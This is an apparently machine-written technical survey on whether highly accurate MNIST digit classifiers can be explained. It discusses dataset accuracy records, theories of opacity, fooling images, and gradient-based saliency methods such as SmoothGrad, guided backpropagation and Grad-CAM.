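# Post-hoc explanations of deep image classifiers, and whether the most accurate digit recognisers can be explained

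## Handwritten digits, the networks that read them, and what counts as an explanation

A deep image classifier is a program that takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a label, such as "cat" or "7". It is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants are called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs match the labels on a large collection of example pictures. The resulting network can be very accurate but also opaque, meaning that a person cannot account for its decisions by inspecting it, even with every weight visible. Post-hoc explanation methods leave the trained network unchanged and try to account for its decisions separately, most often with a picture that highlights the pixels behind an answer. Researchers disagree about whether these accounts are true of the network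 and whether they help anyone.

Handwritten digits make a convenient test case for that disagreement. The images are tiny, nearly everyone can read them, and networks make almost no mistakes on them.

### The MNIST dataset

The standard collection of handwritten digits is MNIST, which Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges had assembled by the summer of 1994. It holds 70,000 grey-scale images of single digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each with a label from 0 to 9. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, so to a computer it is a list of 784 numbers, from 0 for the background to 255 for the middle of a pen stroke.

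In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) worked out how the MNIST images were made, since the original processing code was lost. The digits come from American high-school students and Census Bureau employees. LeCun and his colleagues scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in a larger grid by its centre of gravity, so the margins are mostly blank and a network never has to search for the digit. The test set is easier than its size suggests, because 48 Census employees wrote 4,999 of its 10,000 digits, so neatly that classifiers make few errors on them.

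The task still needs more than a simple linear rule, which would multiply each pixel by a weight, add up the results, and compare the sum with a threshold. Hajnal (2026), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, checked whether any such rule could divide the training images without error. Linear rules can separate 38 of the 45 pairs of digits. The exceptions are 2 and 3, 2 and 8, 3 and 5, 3 and 8, 5 and 8, 4 and 9, and 7 and 9. No linear rule separates any one digit from the other nine.

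### One image through a small network

Convolutional networks do much better. They keep the two-dimensional layout of the image, which is lost when the image is turned into a plain list of 784 numbers. *Lecture 5*, from the Stanford course slides of Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), introduces convolutional networks with this point. A good example is Chollet's *Simple MNIST convnet* (2015), a short demonstration program for the software library Keras. The tutorial *Example CNN ConvNet* counts the network's parameters (the weights and the added constants called biases) layer by layer.

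Suppose the image is a 7. The network's first layer has 32 filters, each a 3 by 3 grid of weights. The network places a filter over the top left corner of the image, multiplies the nine pixels by the nine weights, and adds up the products and a bias. It then moves the filter one pixel along and repeats. A 3 by 3 window fits into a 28 by 28 image in 26 by 26 positions, so each filter produces a 26 by 26 map of results. One filter might give high values along horizontal strokes and so pick out the bar of the 7. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative value with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, the whole network would reduce to a single linear rule. Each filter has nine weights and one bias, so the layer has 32 × 10 = 320 parameters.

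Max pooling then keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, which shrinks the 32 maps to 13 by 13 and needs no parameters. A second layer of 64 filters works on all 32 maps at once, so each filter has 3 × 3 × 32 = 288 weights and a bias, and the layer has 18,496 parameters. It produces 64 maps of 11 by 11. A second round of pooling cuts these to 5 by 5, dropping the last row and column because 11 is odd.

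What remains is a list of 5 × 5 × 64 = 1,600 numbers, each of which depends on a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in the original image. The final, dense layer computes ten weighted sums of this list, one per digit, with 16,010 parameters. These ten sums are the logits: the scores for the classes before the network turns them into probabilities. The softmax function does the turning,

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)},$$

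where $z_i$ is the logit of digit $i$. Only differences between logits matter here. If the logit for 7 is three higher than the logit for 2, the network gives 7 about twenty times the probability of 2, whatever the two values are. The network's answer is the digit with the highest probability.

The network has 34,826 parameters in total, which is tiny by modern standards, and after training it classifies 99.22 per cent of the test images correctly. Anyone can print the weights and repeat the calculation by hand, but a single image takes about 2.4 million multiplications, and no step is labelled "crossbar" or "loop".

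### How accurate the best recognisers are

*Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (Baek, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 92.50 per cent accuracy for a purely linear classifier, which has one weight per pixel for each digit. The best result for a single network comes from *No Routing Needed Between Capsules* (Byerly, Kalganova and Dear, 2020), which uses a convolutional network with about 1.5 million parameters and replaces the dense layer with groups of numbers known as capsules. To reach higher accuracy, researchers combine networks into an ensemble and let them vote. *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports the highest accuracy, using nine networks in three groups of three. Each group takes a majority vote, and then the groups vote.

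| Recogniser | Test accuracy (%) | Images missed out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (Baek and colleagues) | 92.50 | 750 |
| Nearest neighbours, support vector machines, simple networks (An and colleagues) | 97–98 | 200–300 |
| Small convolutional network (*Example CNN ConvNet*) | 99.22 | 78 |
| Best single network (Byerly and colleagues) | 99.83 | 17 |
| Ensemble (Byerly and colleagues) | 99.87 | 13 |
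| Ensemble of ensembles (An and colleagues) | 99.91 | 9 |

Hajnal still gives 99.91 per cent as the best published result. *Handwritten digit recognition* (Ben Noureddine, 2025) reports a higher figure, 99.97 per cent, for a hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer. But the article describes this as "training and validation accuracy" on its own 80–20 split of the data, so it is not a test-set record. The same comparison lists a plain convolutional network at 99.90 per cent, but that is the network's training accuracy, and it scored 99.23 per cent on test images.

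The genuine records should be discounted somewhat too. MNIST has no separate set of images for choosing between models, and *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007) warned that this leads people to tune on the test data. An and colleagues saved each network at the point in training when its test accuracy peaked, then built their record ensemble from the groups with the best test scores. When they combined groups at random, accuracy averaged 99.81 per cent. Byerly and colleagues tried every possible ensemble of their trained networks, and in their better family of designs only 248 out of roughly 13 billion reached 99.87 per cent.

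The gap between 13 misses and 9 does not mean much either. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval for 13 misses in 10,000 images is 13 plus or minus 7. Comparing two classifiers on the same images is more precise, and Yadav and Bottou show that four fewer errors can be enough to call one better. But a net difference of four passes their test only if the better classifier misses nothing that the other gets right, and the test assumes a single comparison, not the best result chosen from a very large number. Yadav and Bottou also recreated 50,000 test digits that LeCun and his colleagues had prepared but never released. LeNet-5, an older convolutional network, missed 0.82 per cent of the official test images and 1.08 per cent of the recreated ones. That difference, 26 images in 10,000, is larger than the total error of any record holder.

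When recognisers are this accurate, wrong labels in the test set become a problem. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag 100 suspicious labels in the MNIST test set and showed each image to five paid reviewers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it, and 15 labels were wrong by this standard. For ten of those images a majority of reviewers chose the digit that the algorithm had proposed, for three a majority saw neither that digit nor the labelled one, and for two there was no majority. Fifteen is a rough count, because reviewers make mistakes and nobody checked the 9,900 labels that the algorithm did not flag.

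Fifteen images is still more than the best ensembles get wrong. A recogniser that misses only nine must have given the recorded label on at least six of the fifteen, and on at least one of the ten where reviewers preferred a different digit. Above about 99.85 per cent accuracy, a higher score may therefore partly reflect agreement with bad labels. Comparisons with people are also uncertain, because the usual figure for human error, 0.2 per cent, is an estimate that nobody had checked on the whole test set when the 2007 comparison repeated it.

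For the purpose of explanation, the most accurate digit recogniser is less special than it sounds. Byerly and colleagues found that 96 separately trained networks gave identical answers on 9,912 of the 10,000 test images, and all but five of those shared answers were right. An explanation of how one of these networks tells a 7 from a 1 would therefore cover most of what matters, whichever network holds the record. An ensemble that decides by majority vote outputs a digit but no logits, so a method that explains logits can only explain its member networks one by one.

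### What an explanation is

A post-hoc explanation accounts for a trained network's decision using a separate procedure that doesn't change the network. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the network read a particular image as a 7, while a global explanation covers how the network decides in general, such as what it looks for in any 7. Local explanations can be combined into a global one. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) find small sets of pixels that alone are enough to produce the network's decision on one image, then group the sets from many images to see what the network relies on overall.

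Most post-hoc methods for images are local and work by attribution. An attribution is a number for each pixel indicating how much it contributed to a given output, usually the logit of the chosen digit. A saliency map displays these numbers as a heat map over the image.

"Contributed" needs a comparison, and the linear classifier shows why. Its logit for 7 is

$$z_7(x) = b_7 + \sum_i w_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, $w_i$ its weight and $b_7$ the bias. On an all-black image every $x_i$ is zero and the logit is just $b_7$. So relative to black, pixel $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$, and the contributions add up exactly to the difference between the logit for this image and the logit for the black one. The reference image is the baseline. The property that attributions add up to the output for the image minus the output for the baseline is completeness.

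Even here the choice of baseline matters. A black pixel always contributes zero when the baseline is black, so the black gap at the top of an open 4 gets no credit, although it is much of what distinguishes the digit from a 9. The gap can get credit if the baseline is the average training image, which Carter and colleagues prefer for masking pixels. In a deep network, ReLU and max pooling also make the effect of one pixel depend on the others. Many different sets of attributions then satisfy completeness, and different methods produce different sets.

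An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the network's output depended on. Sometimes this is easy to check. In the small network above, the second pooling step discards the last row and column of its input. Tracing the filters back shows that the bottom two rows and right-hand two columns of the image cannot affect the output, so a saliency map that highlights them is unfaithful. Usually there is no such easy check. An explanation is plausible if it looks right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. It is useful if it measurably helps a person do some task, such as predicting or catching the network's errors.

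Suppose a network misreads a handwritten 4 as a 9, and its score for 9 depends on the long straight tail and hardly changes when the top of the digit is opened or closed. A saliency map that highlights the nearly closed top is plausible but unfaithful. It will convince almost anyone, because people look there to tell a 4 from a 9. A map that highlights the tail is faithful, though many people would think the method was at fault. To test whether faithful maps are also useful, researchers could show people a batch of them, then ask which of the next fifty 4s the network will misread. If they guess no better than people who saw only the images and the network's answers, the faithful maps did not help them with that task. The unfaithful map might still prompt a clerk sorting post to look again at the top of the digit, see that it is open, and correct the 9 to a 4.

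## The claim that the most accurate digit recognisers are unexplainable

Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2024) state the claim most bluntly. In *An AI Architecture with the Capability to Explain Recognition Results*, they contrast their own explainable recogniser with the "leading unexplainable machine learning methods", and they count ordinary neural networks among these. Some post-hoc methods analyse a network's weights, and others highlight the areas of the image that contributed to a decision. Whitten and colleagues grant that both help a little, but object that neither has explained "in plain terms" why the network decided as it did.

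The complaint is that a saliency map shows which part of an image mattered, but the viewer has to work out why. If the map for a 7 highlights the top bar, the bar may have counted because it is straight, sits high in the image, ends in a corner, or is not closed into a loop. Whitten and colleagues want a sentence that names properties of the digit, for example that this is a 4 because of its strokes, endpoints and corners.

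They define unexplainability accordingly, as what happens when no nameable property of the image accounts for the decision, and they put a number on it. Their recogniser consists of several classifiers that vote. Each classifier $j$ has a weight $E_{j,d}$ for how well it recognises digit $d$, and a mark $X_j$ between 0 and 1 for how explainable it is. The explainability of a decision for $d$ is

$$Ex_d = \frac{\sum_j E_{j,d}\,X_j}{\sum_j E_{j,d}},$$

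where the sums run over the classifiers that voted for $d$. In practice $X_j$ is 1 for a classifier that works on a named property, such as circles or endpoints, and 0 for one that works on the original image. Case Western Reserve University's *Explainable AI Architectures* (2025), a set of slides from the same project, accordingly lists a convolutional network with 99.4 per cent accuracy on MNIST as having an average explainability of zero.

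That zero is an assumption. The designers fixed it before the network had processed any images, and nothing about the network's weights or behaviour could have raised it. The classifiers that score 1 are of the same types as the one that scores 0, but they receive a processed image, such as one with the pen strokes thinned to a skeleton. The score therefore records whether a person can name what went into a classifier, and how the classifier turns that input into a digit remains unexplained.

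The slides also make the stronger claim that neural networks "cannot explain their inferences". This is obviously true in one sense, since a digit network outputs ten scores and no reasons. But a thermostat cannot explain itself either, and people still understand how it works. Whether a separate procedure can explain the network is a different question, and on this the 2024 paper makes a more limited claim, reporting only what existing methods have so far failed to do.

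A network doesn't need record accuracy to be called a black box. Whitten and colleagues apply the label to a plain network with two hidden layers of 128 units. Networks of this type score 98.3 per cent in the slides, less than the small convolutional network described earlier. Accuracy matters to the claim because recognisers whose features people can name have tended to be less accurate. *A nonsynaptic memory based neural network for hand written digit* (2022), from another group, also calls deep digit classifiers black boxes. The alternative it proposes, which stores lines and circles in ten artificial neurons, reaches 86 per cent. If such recognisers matched the best networks, people could use them instead of the opaque ones.

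### Looking for strokes in the weights

Whitten and colleagues assert, more than argue, that networks are opaque. The sociologist Jenna Burrell did argue for this in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), using a digit network with only 25 hidden units, which compute the intermediate values between the pixels and the answer. Each hidden unit multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so anyone can draw the weights of all 25 units as pictures in the shape of the input image.

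A person designing such a network by hand would probably assign each unit a shape to detect, such as a horizontal bar, a closed loop or a diagonal, and a later step would combine a bar and a diagonal into a 7. Burrell found no such shapes in the pictures. Retraining the network from another random start gives different weights that are no easier to read.

The example is strong because the network is tiny and nothing about it is secret. Neither a company's refusal to publish its code nor a lack of technical skill can be the obstacle to explaining it.

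The point about retraining is weaker than it seems. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, does not change what the network computes. A network with 25 hidden units therefore has 25!, or about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$, equivalent orderings, so part of the difference between two training runs may be only in the order of the units. Even real differences in the weights can leave the behaviour almost unchanged, as the near-identical answers of Byerly and colleagues' networks show.

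The missing bars and loops are better evidence, but they show only that a person cannot interpret the parts of this network one at a time by eye. Several units might still respond to a bar together, though none does so alone, and testing this would require experiments on the network.

Burrell also concedes that human character recognition is opaque. People asked why a digit is a 7 will mention the bar and the slanted stroke, but they recognised the digit before they thought of any reason, and they cannot check whether the reason they give is how they recognised it. Human readers may therefore meet the demand for reasons in plain terms only by giving plausible reasons.

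How people recognise digits is a doubtful guide to how networks do it. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) points out that people and networks may do equally well on MNIST without learning or thinking in the same way. The paper also says that people represent a character as a sequence of pen strokes and the relations between them. If a network doesn't represent digits this way, an explanation in terms of strokes could accurately describe how its reader recognises a digit but not how the network does.

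### Where the opacity comes from

Philosophers of science distinguish two kinds of opacity. A network is opaque at inference if experts who inspect it cannot explain, in general, why its inputs produce the outputs they do. It is opaque in training if they cannot explain how the training data produced its weights. Someone who asks "why did it read this as a 7?" may want to know which feature of the image mattered, such as the bar at the top, or which training images made the network respond to such bars.

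Writers on the subject have blamed five properties of deep networks:

- They have a very large number of parameters.
- They compute with continuous quantities instead of yes-or-no values.
- They are nonlinear.
- Their intermediate values have no assigned meaning.
- They learn from small random batches of data, so the order of the examples affects the result.

We can test whether each property really causes opacity by adding it to a model that everyone finds transparent and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. A small decision tree, which is a short set of nested if-then questions, is one such model.

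Most of the suspected causes of opacity do not make a model opaque. A small decision tree is nonlinear but easy to follow, even if its questions concern quantities, such as how much ink is in the top third of the image, or if it combines several quantities into one that has no everyday name. No reader could follow a tree with a million questions, so size alone is enough to make a model opaque at inference. Size alone does not make training opaque, because in some very large models each parameter is a simple statistic that anyone could recompute from the data. Learning from batches in a random order does make training opaque, because even in a network with two weights, their values may depend on thousands of images, seen in an order that nobody recorded.

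On this analysis, neural networks are hard to explain because they are large, and any other calculation of that size would be equally hard to explain. The network's calculation can be printed out in full, but it is too long for a person to follow. Making the network linear, or restricting its weights to two values, would not help if it stayed large. A person would need a summary, and a shorter summary leaves out more of what the network does.

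Digit recognisers suggest that size is not the only thing that makes a model hard to explain. A linear classifier for MNIST has 784 × 10 weights and 10 biases, or 7,850 parameters, far more than anyone can keep in mind. Yet ten pictures, one per digit, show everything it has learned, because each pixel has the same effect on the scores whatever the other pixels are. The small convolutional network has only about four and a half times as many parameters, but no set of ten pictures can show everything it has learned, because the effect of each pixel depends on the others.

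Defenders of the size account can fairly reply that the linear classifier is somewhat opaque too, because nobody looking at the ten pictures can add up 784 terms by eye. They can also rightly point out that two or three ReLUs in a row are easy enough to trace when there are few inputs. Still, these points suggest that the length of the shortest good summary matters more than the number of parameters, and how short that summary can be depends a lot on nonlinearity.

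### Images that fool digit networks

So far, the case for opacity rests on what people see, or fail to see, when they look inside a network. The way networks behave on odd images also supports it. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly makes altered copies of images and keeps the ones that score best. Each image's score was the confidence of LeNet, a convolutional network trained on MNIST, that the image was a particular digit.

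One version of the algorithm altered pixels individually and produced irregular images. The other altered a small program that draws patterns and produced more regular images with recognisable strokes. Both versions produced images that LeNet classed as digits with 99.99 per cent confidence but that people could not recognise as digits. The version that altered individual pixels reached that confidence for every digit in fewer than 50 generations in every run.

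The figure of 99.99 per cent is less strange than it sounds. Softmax has to divide all the probability among the ten digits, because "not a digit" is not an option. If the nine other digits are tied and the logit for 7 leads them by $d$, then

$$p_7 = \frac{e^d}{e^d + 9},$$

and $p_7$ reaches 0.9999 when $d$ is about 11.4. The confidence measures a lead over nine rivals, and an image can have a large lead without looking much like a 7. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* suggests that evolution exploits the particular features by which the network tells digits apart. If ink in a certain spot is common in 7s and rare in other digits, ink there will raise the score for 7 even when the rest of the 7 is missing.

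Adversarial digits work in the opposite direction. Someone starts from a real digit and makes a small change, chosen so that the network's answer switches while a person still sees the original digit. A linear classifier shows how many tiny changes can add up. Let $w_{7,i}$ and $w_{1,i}$ be the weights of pixel $i$ for 7 and for 1. Shifting every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction favours 1, reduces the lead of 7 over 1 by

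$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_{7,i} - w_{1,i}|.$$

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the weights differ by 0.05 on average, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. With 784 pixels the lead falls by 3.9, enough to overturn odds of nearly 50 to 1. (On a real digit the effect is smaller, because black pixels cannot get any darker.)

This calculation also shows a gap in the argument that a classifier must be opaque if images can fool it. Being easy to fool and being hard to explain are separate faults, and a network may have either without the other. The linear classifier can be fooled, yet it is about as transparent as an image classifier can be, and the formula gives the exact reason the attack works.

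The fooling images are evidence against the explanation most people would give first, that LeNet uses the same features as a person. If it recognised a 7 only by detecting a bar joined to a slanted stroke, it should not label an image as a 7 with almost complete confidence when nobody can find a 7 in it. This explanation predicts the network's answers well on ordinary digits but badly on the fooling images.

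Perhaps people can see more in such images than they first report. In one of the experiments in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, 200 people looked at eight images that resemble coloured television static but that networks classify as objects such as a robin or a centipede. They saw one label at a time, with five photographs of the object, and picked the image that fitted it best. They were able to match the images to the networks' labels. The experiments also included altered MNIST digits. If people can predict a network's label, the features behind it must be at least partly familiar to them.

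*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes this. Its reanalysis and five further experiments found that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied widely between people and images. Much of the remaining agreement looked like educated guessing from superficial features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. When the experiments controlled for these factors, agreement dropped almost to chance. People seldom chose the machine's label, even for images that several networks confidently labelled the same way.

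The criticism is convincing for pictures of objects, because choosing the best of eight images is far easier than saying what one of them shows. It is harder to judge how far the criticism applies to digits. MNIST images have no colour to guess from, but there are only ten possible answers, which makes a lucky match more likely.

### Four versions of the claim

"Unexplainable" can mean at least four things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

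| Version of the claim | What it denies | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No plain-language reason | That anyone can say in ordinary words why the network gave an answer | Reasons that correctly predict how the answer changes when someone edits the image |
| No faithful local account | That any method correctly reports what a single decision depended on | A method whose reports hold up when researchers check them against the network |
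| No global account | That anyone can say how the network decides in general | A description much simpler than the network that reproduces its answers, mistakes included |
| Impossible in principle | That any method, present or future, could make an accurate network understandable | One accurate network that people understand completely |

Whitten and colleagues' objection to existing methods is a version of this claim that concerns reasons given in plain language. Such a reason can be tested by editing the image. If a digit is classified as a 4 because its top is open, closing the gap should lower the logit for 4 relative to the logit for 9, and an edit of similar size elsewhere should have less effect. One reason that passed this test would disprove the claim that plain-language reasons are never available, but a fair test would need a large sample of decisions, including errors.

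A faithful local explanation does not have to be in ordinary words. A list of 784 pixel attributions might report exactly what a decision depended on. In *Clarifying Model Transparency*, Raj (2025) accepts local explanations of this sort but denies that they add up to global understanding. Raj's example is a heat map for one MNIST image of a 7, made with SHAP, a method that uses game theory to divide the credit for an output among the pixels. Red pixels count towards 7 and blue pixels count against it. In Raj's view, the map explains why the network gave this image its label, but it remains unclear how thousands or millions of weights turn pixels into digits in general.

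The distinction is sound, but the example does not show that the local explanation succeeds. Raj did not check the map against the network's behaviour, and lists the difficulty of validating such explanations among the field's open problems. The explanation is that the network classified the image as a 7 because it focused on pixels typical of a 7, which anyone could have guessed without running the network.

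Raj has a stronger case in holding that local explanations do not automatically produce a global one. A reader with a map for each of the 10,000 test images would still have to find the rule behind them, and the maps would not explain why LeNet classifies the evolved images as digits. A correct global account, however, can be applied to any single image, so refuting the claim that a recogniser has no global explanation would also refute the claim that it has no local ones.

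High accuracy makes a global account difficult to test. The description "it outputs the correct digit" matches the small convolutional network on almost every test image but doesn't explain how the network works. A serious account would have to predict the network's mistakes or its answers on altered images. The record ensemble makes too few mistakes to test an account on. Fooling images are useful because the network's answer differs from the correct one, and researchers can make as many of these images as they like.

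The claim that explanation is impossible in principle is literally false, because a printout of the whole calculation behind an answer is a complete and faithful account of it. The claim is worth arguing about only if it means that no account short enough for a person to follow could also be accurate. Establishing that would require an argument that the network's behaviour cannot be compressed beyond a certain point without serious loss. The failures of current methods, illegible weights and confident answers to meaningless images cannot establish it. Fully understanding one accurate network would refute the claim for accurate networks as a class, although a defender could still say that this network was unusually simple and that the record holders work differently inside.

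## Saliency maps computed by passing a signal back through the network

Most methods for explaining a single decision reuse backpropagation, the procedure used to train the network. During training, backpropagation starts at the output and works back one layer at a time, calculating how the output would change if each weight changed slightly. It can also continue past the first layer to the pixels and calculate the gradient of a logit with respect to the image. For each pixel, this gradient gives the rate at which the logit rises as that pixel gets brighter. One backward pass computes the rates for all 784 pixels of a digit.

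The backward pass follows a fixed rule at each kind of layer. At a weighted sum, it multiplies the signal by the weights. At a ReLU, it passes the signal on unchanged if the ReLU's input was positive, and stops it otherwise. At max pooling, it sends the signal only to the largest value in each block. Some saliency methods change one of these rules, and others keep the rules but combine the resulting gradient with the image.

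A toy network with two pixels and a single unit is enough to show the differences. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

where brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. The unit is a crude stroke detector that responds only when the two pixels together are brighter than 1. For the image (1, 1) the output is 1, and for the black image (0, 0) it is 0. The function treats the pixels alike, so one would expect each to get half the credit for the output of 1. Several of the standard methods give a different answer.

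### The plain gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, proposed using the gradient itself as a saliency map. They started from the linear classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

$$z_c(x) \approx w^\top x + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}\right|_{x_0}.$$

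The map shows the absolute value $|w_i|$ for each pixel. A high value means that a small change to the pixel would change the score a lot. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that it makes sense to keep the sign for MNIST. The ink is always white, so a positive gradient means that more ink there would raise the score.

In the two-pixel example the gradient is (1, 1). This correctly describes how sensitive the output is to each pixel, but not how much each pixel contributes to it. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with two investments that will together be worth $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$ in ten years. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so any extra money should go into the second investment. But someone who put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000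 into the second will get 105,000 from the first and only 10,000 from the second.

The gradient can also be zero or close to it where a pixel matters most. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is responsible for the whole output. Digit networks have this saturation problem if the map explains a probability instead of a logit. The slope of the softmax is $p(1-p)$, so at 99.99 per cent confidence it shrinks the gradient about ten-thousandfold. The problem is worse for an ensemble that decides by majority vote, because a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes a vote, so the gradient is zero for nearly every image.

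Using logits avoids the problem with probabilities, but the map can then highlight pixels that have no effect on the answer. For example, a pixel that raises all ten logits equally will stand out on the map for 3. For a 3 that might be an 8, the gradient of $z_3 - z_8$ is more informative because equal effects on the two logits cancel.

The best-known complaint about gradient maps is that they look noisy, with bright pixels scattered around the image. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that these scattered pixels may accurately reflect how the network works. They suspected otherwise after finding that the derivative for one pixel changed sharply along a short line of images, even though the images all looked the same to a person and the network classified them all correctly.

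### Smoothing and filtering the gradient

Smilkov and colleagues' remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \eta_k), \qquad \eta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where $M_c$ is the plain gradient map for class $c$. They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the brightness range worked well on photographs, and that more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. They also tried the method on an MNIST network, where adding noise during training sharpened the maps further.

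For the image (1, 1), SmoothGrad leaves the map almost unchanged at (1, 1), because at 20 per cent noise only about one copy in 5,000 falls below the detector's threshold. The image (0.5, 0.5) is exactly on the threshold, so half its noisy copies switch the unit on and the map is (0.5, 0.5), although the output for the image itself is zero.

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image amounts to taking the gradient of a blurred version of the network. The map may describe that blurred network well, but the original network made the decision. On MNIST, the noise also puts grey specks on a background that is almost always clean black in training. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps to compare with, so they checked by eye whether the highlights fell on the object in 200 random images. Their evidence therefore concerns how plausible the maps look. They concede that the maps may be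 sharper for reasons other than the one they propose.

Guided backpropagation gets much crisper pictures by changing the rule at each ReLU. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced it as a way to visualise what the units of a network respond to. Let $y$ be the ReLU's input during classification and $R$ the signal that arrives from above on the way back. The plain gradient passes on $R$ whenever $y$ is positive. Guided backpropagation also requires $R$ to be positive:

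$$R_{\text{passed}} = R \cdot \mathbb{1}[y > 0] \cdot \mathbb{1}[R > 0].$$

The result is no longer a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues say. In the two-pixel example, the guided version equals the gradient because no signal is negative. For $\max(0, x_1) - \max(0, x_2)$ at (1, 1), however, the gradient is (1, −1) and the guided version is (1, 0), so the map no longer shows the evidence against the class.

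The more serious weakness is that the crispness may have little to do with the decision. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed a convolutional network with one hidden layer and random weights. They proved that with enough filters, the guided map is approximately the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain. Filters that respond to a patch of the image resemble it slightly, on average, because the ReLU zeroes the output of filters that point the other way. Guided backpropagation adds up the responding filters with positive signs only, so their random differences cancel and the slight resemblances add up to reproduce the patch. The plain gradient adds them with mixed signs, which cancels the resemblance too and leaves noise.

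The theorem covers random weights, but Nie and colleagues saw the same behaviour in VGG-16, a large network trained on photographs. When they switched to a different class for a picture of a tabby cat, the plain gradient changed greatly but the guided map hardly changed. A method that produces a good picture from untrained weights cannot be relying on anything the network has learned. This failure would be particularly easy to miss on digits, because most people would accept a clean copy of the 7 as an explanation of why the network classified it as a 7.

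### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the gradient back only as far as the last convolutional layer, whose maps still have the layout of the image but respond to larger parts of an object. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th map in that layer, with $Z$ positions. Its weight for class $c$ is the average gradient over all positions, and the saliency map is the weighted sum of the maps with negative values removed:

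$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Finally, Grad-CAM stretches the map to the size of the image. Unlike guided backpropagation, it gives clearly different maps for different classes, such as a cat and a dog in the same photograph.

Grad-CAM's obvious weakness is its coarse map. In the two-pixel example, the last layer has only one unit, so Grad-CAM produces a single cell with the value 1 covering both pixels. For VGG-16, the map of a whole photograph is a 14 by 14 grid. For the small digit network described earlier, the grid is 11 by 11. Each of its cells depends on a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, and the digits are at most 20 pixels high, so one patch can easily contain both the gap in an open 4 and the strokes on either side of it.

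Selvaraju and colleagues recover the detail by multiplying the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, and call the result Guided Grad-CAM. This seems a poor solution, because the fine detail comes from guided backpropagation, which Nie and colleagues showed largely copies the image.

Averaging the gradient over positions causes a less visible problem. Suppose one map detects horizontal strokes, and such a stroke raises the logit for 7 by 1 at the top of the image and lowers it by 1 at the bottom. The average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the map zero weight, even if a stroke at the top produced the 7. Averaging the gradient loses nothing in networks that average each map over the whole image just before the final layer, because every position then has the same weight. But the small digit network has a separate weight for each position, and the position of a stroke matters a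 lot in digits.

Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, describe Grad-CAM as a heuristic without solid theoretical backing. As part of their evidence for the method, Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well it locates objects in photographs. Boxes drawn around Grad-CAM's highlights had an error rate of 56.5 per cent, compared with 61.1 per cent for the plain gradient. This shows that the highlights tend to fall on the object, but not that the network used those parts of it.

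### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

To get from sensitivity to contribution, the simplest step is to multiply each pixel's gradient by its brightness:

$$a_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

For a linear classifier, this equals the $w_i x_i$ from the earlier sections. In the two-pixel example it gives (1, 1), which sums to 2, although the output is 1.

The missing −1 is the bias. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, describe a method called FullGrad that keeps track of it. For a ReLU network,

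$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j},$$

where the $b_j$ are all the biases in the network. Here the pixels contribute 2 and the bias contributes −1 × 1, and the total is right. FullGrad then draws the bias terms as extra heat maps, at the price of some rescaling that breaks the exact sum.

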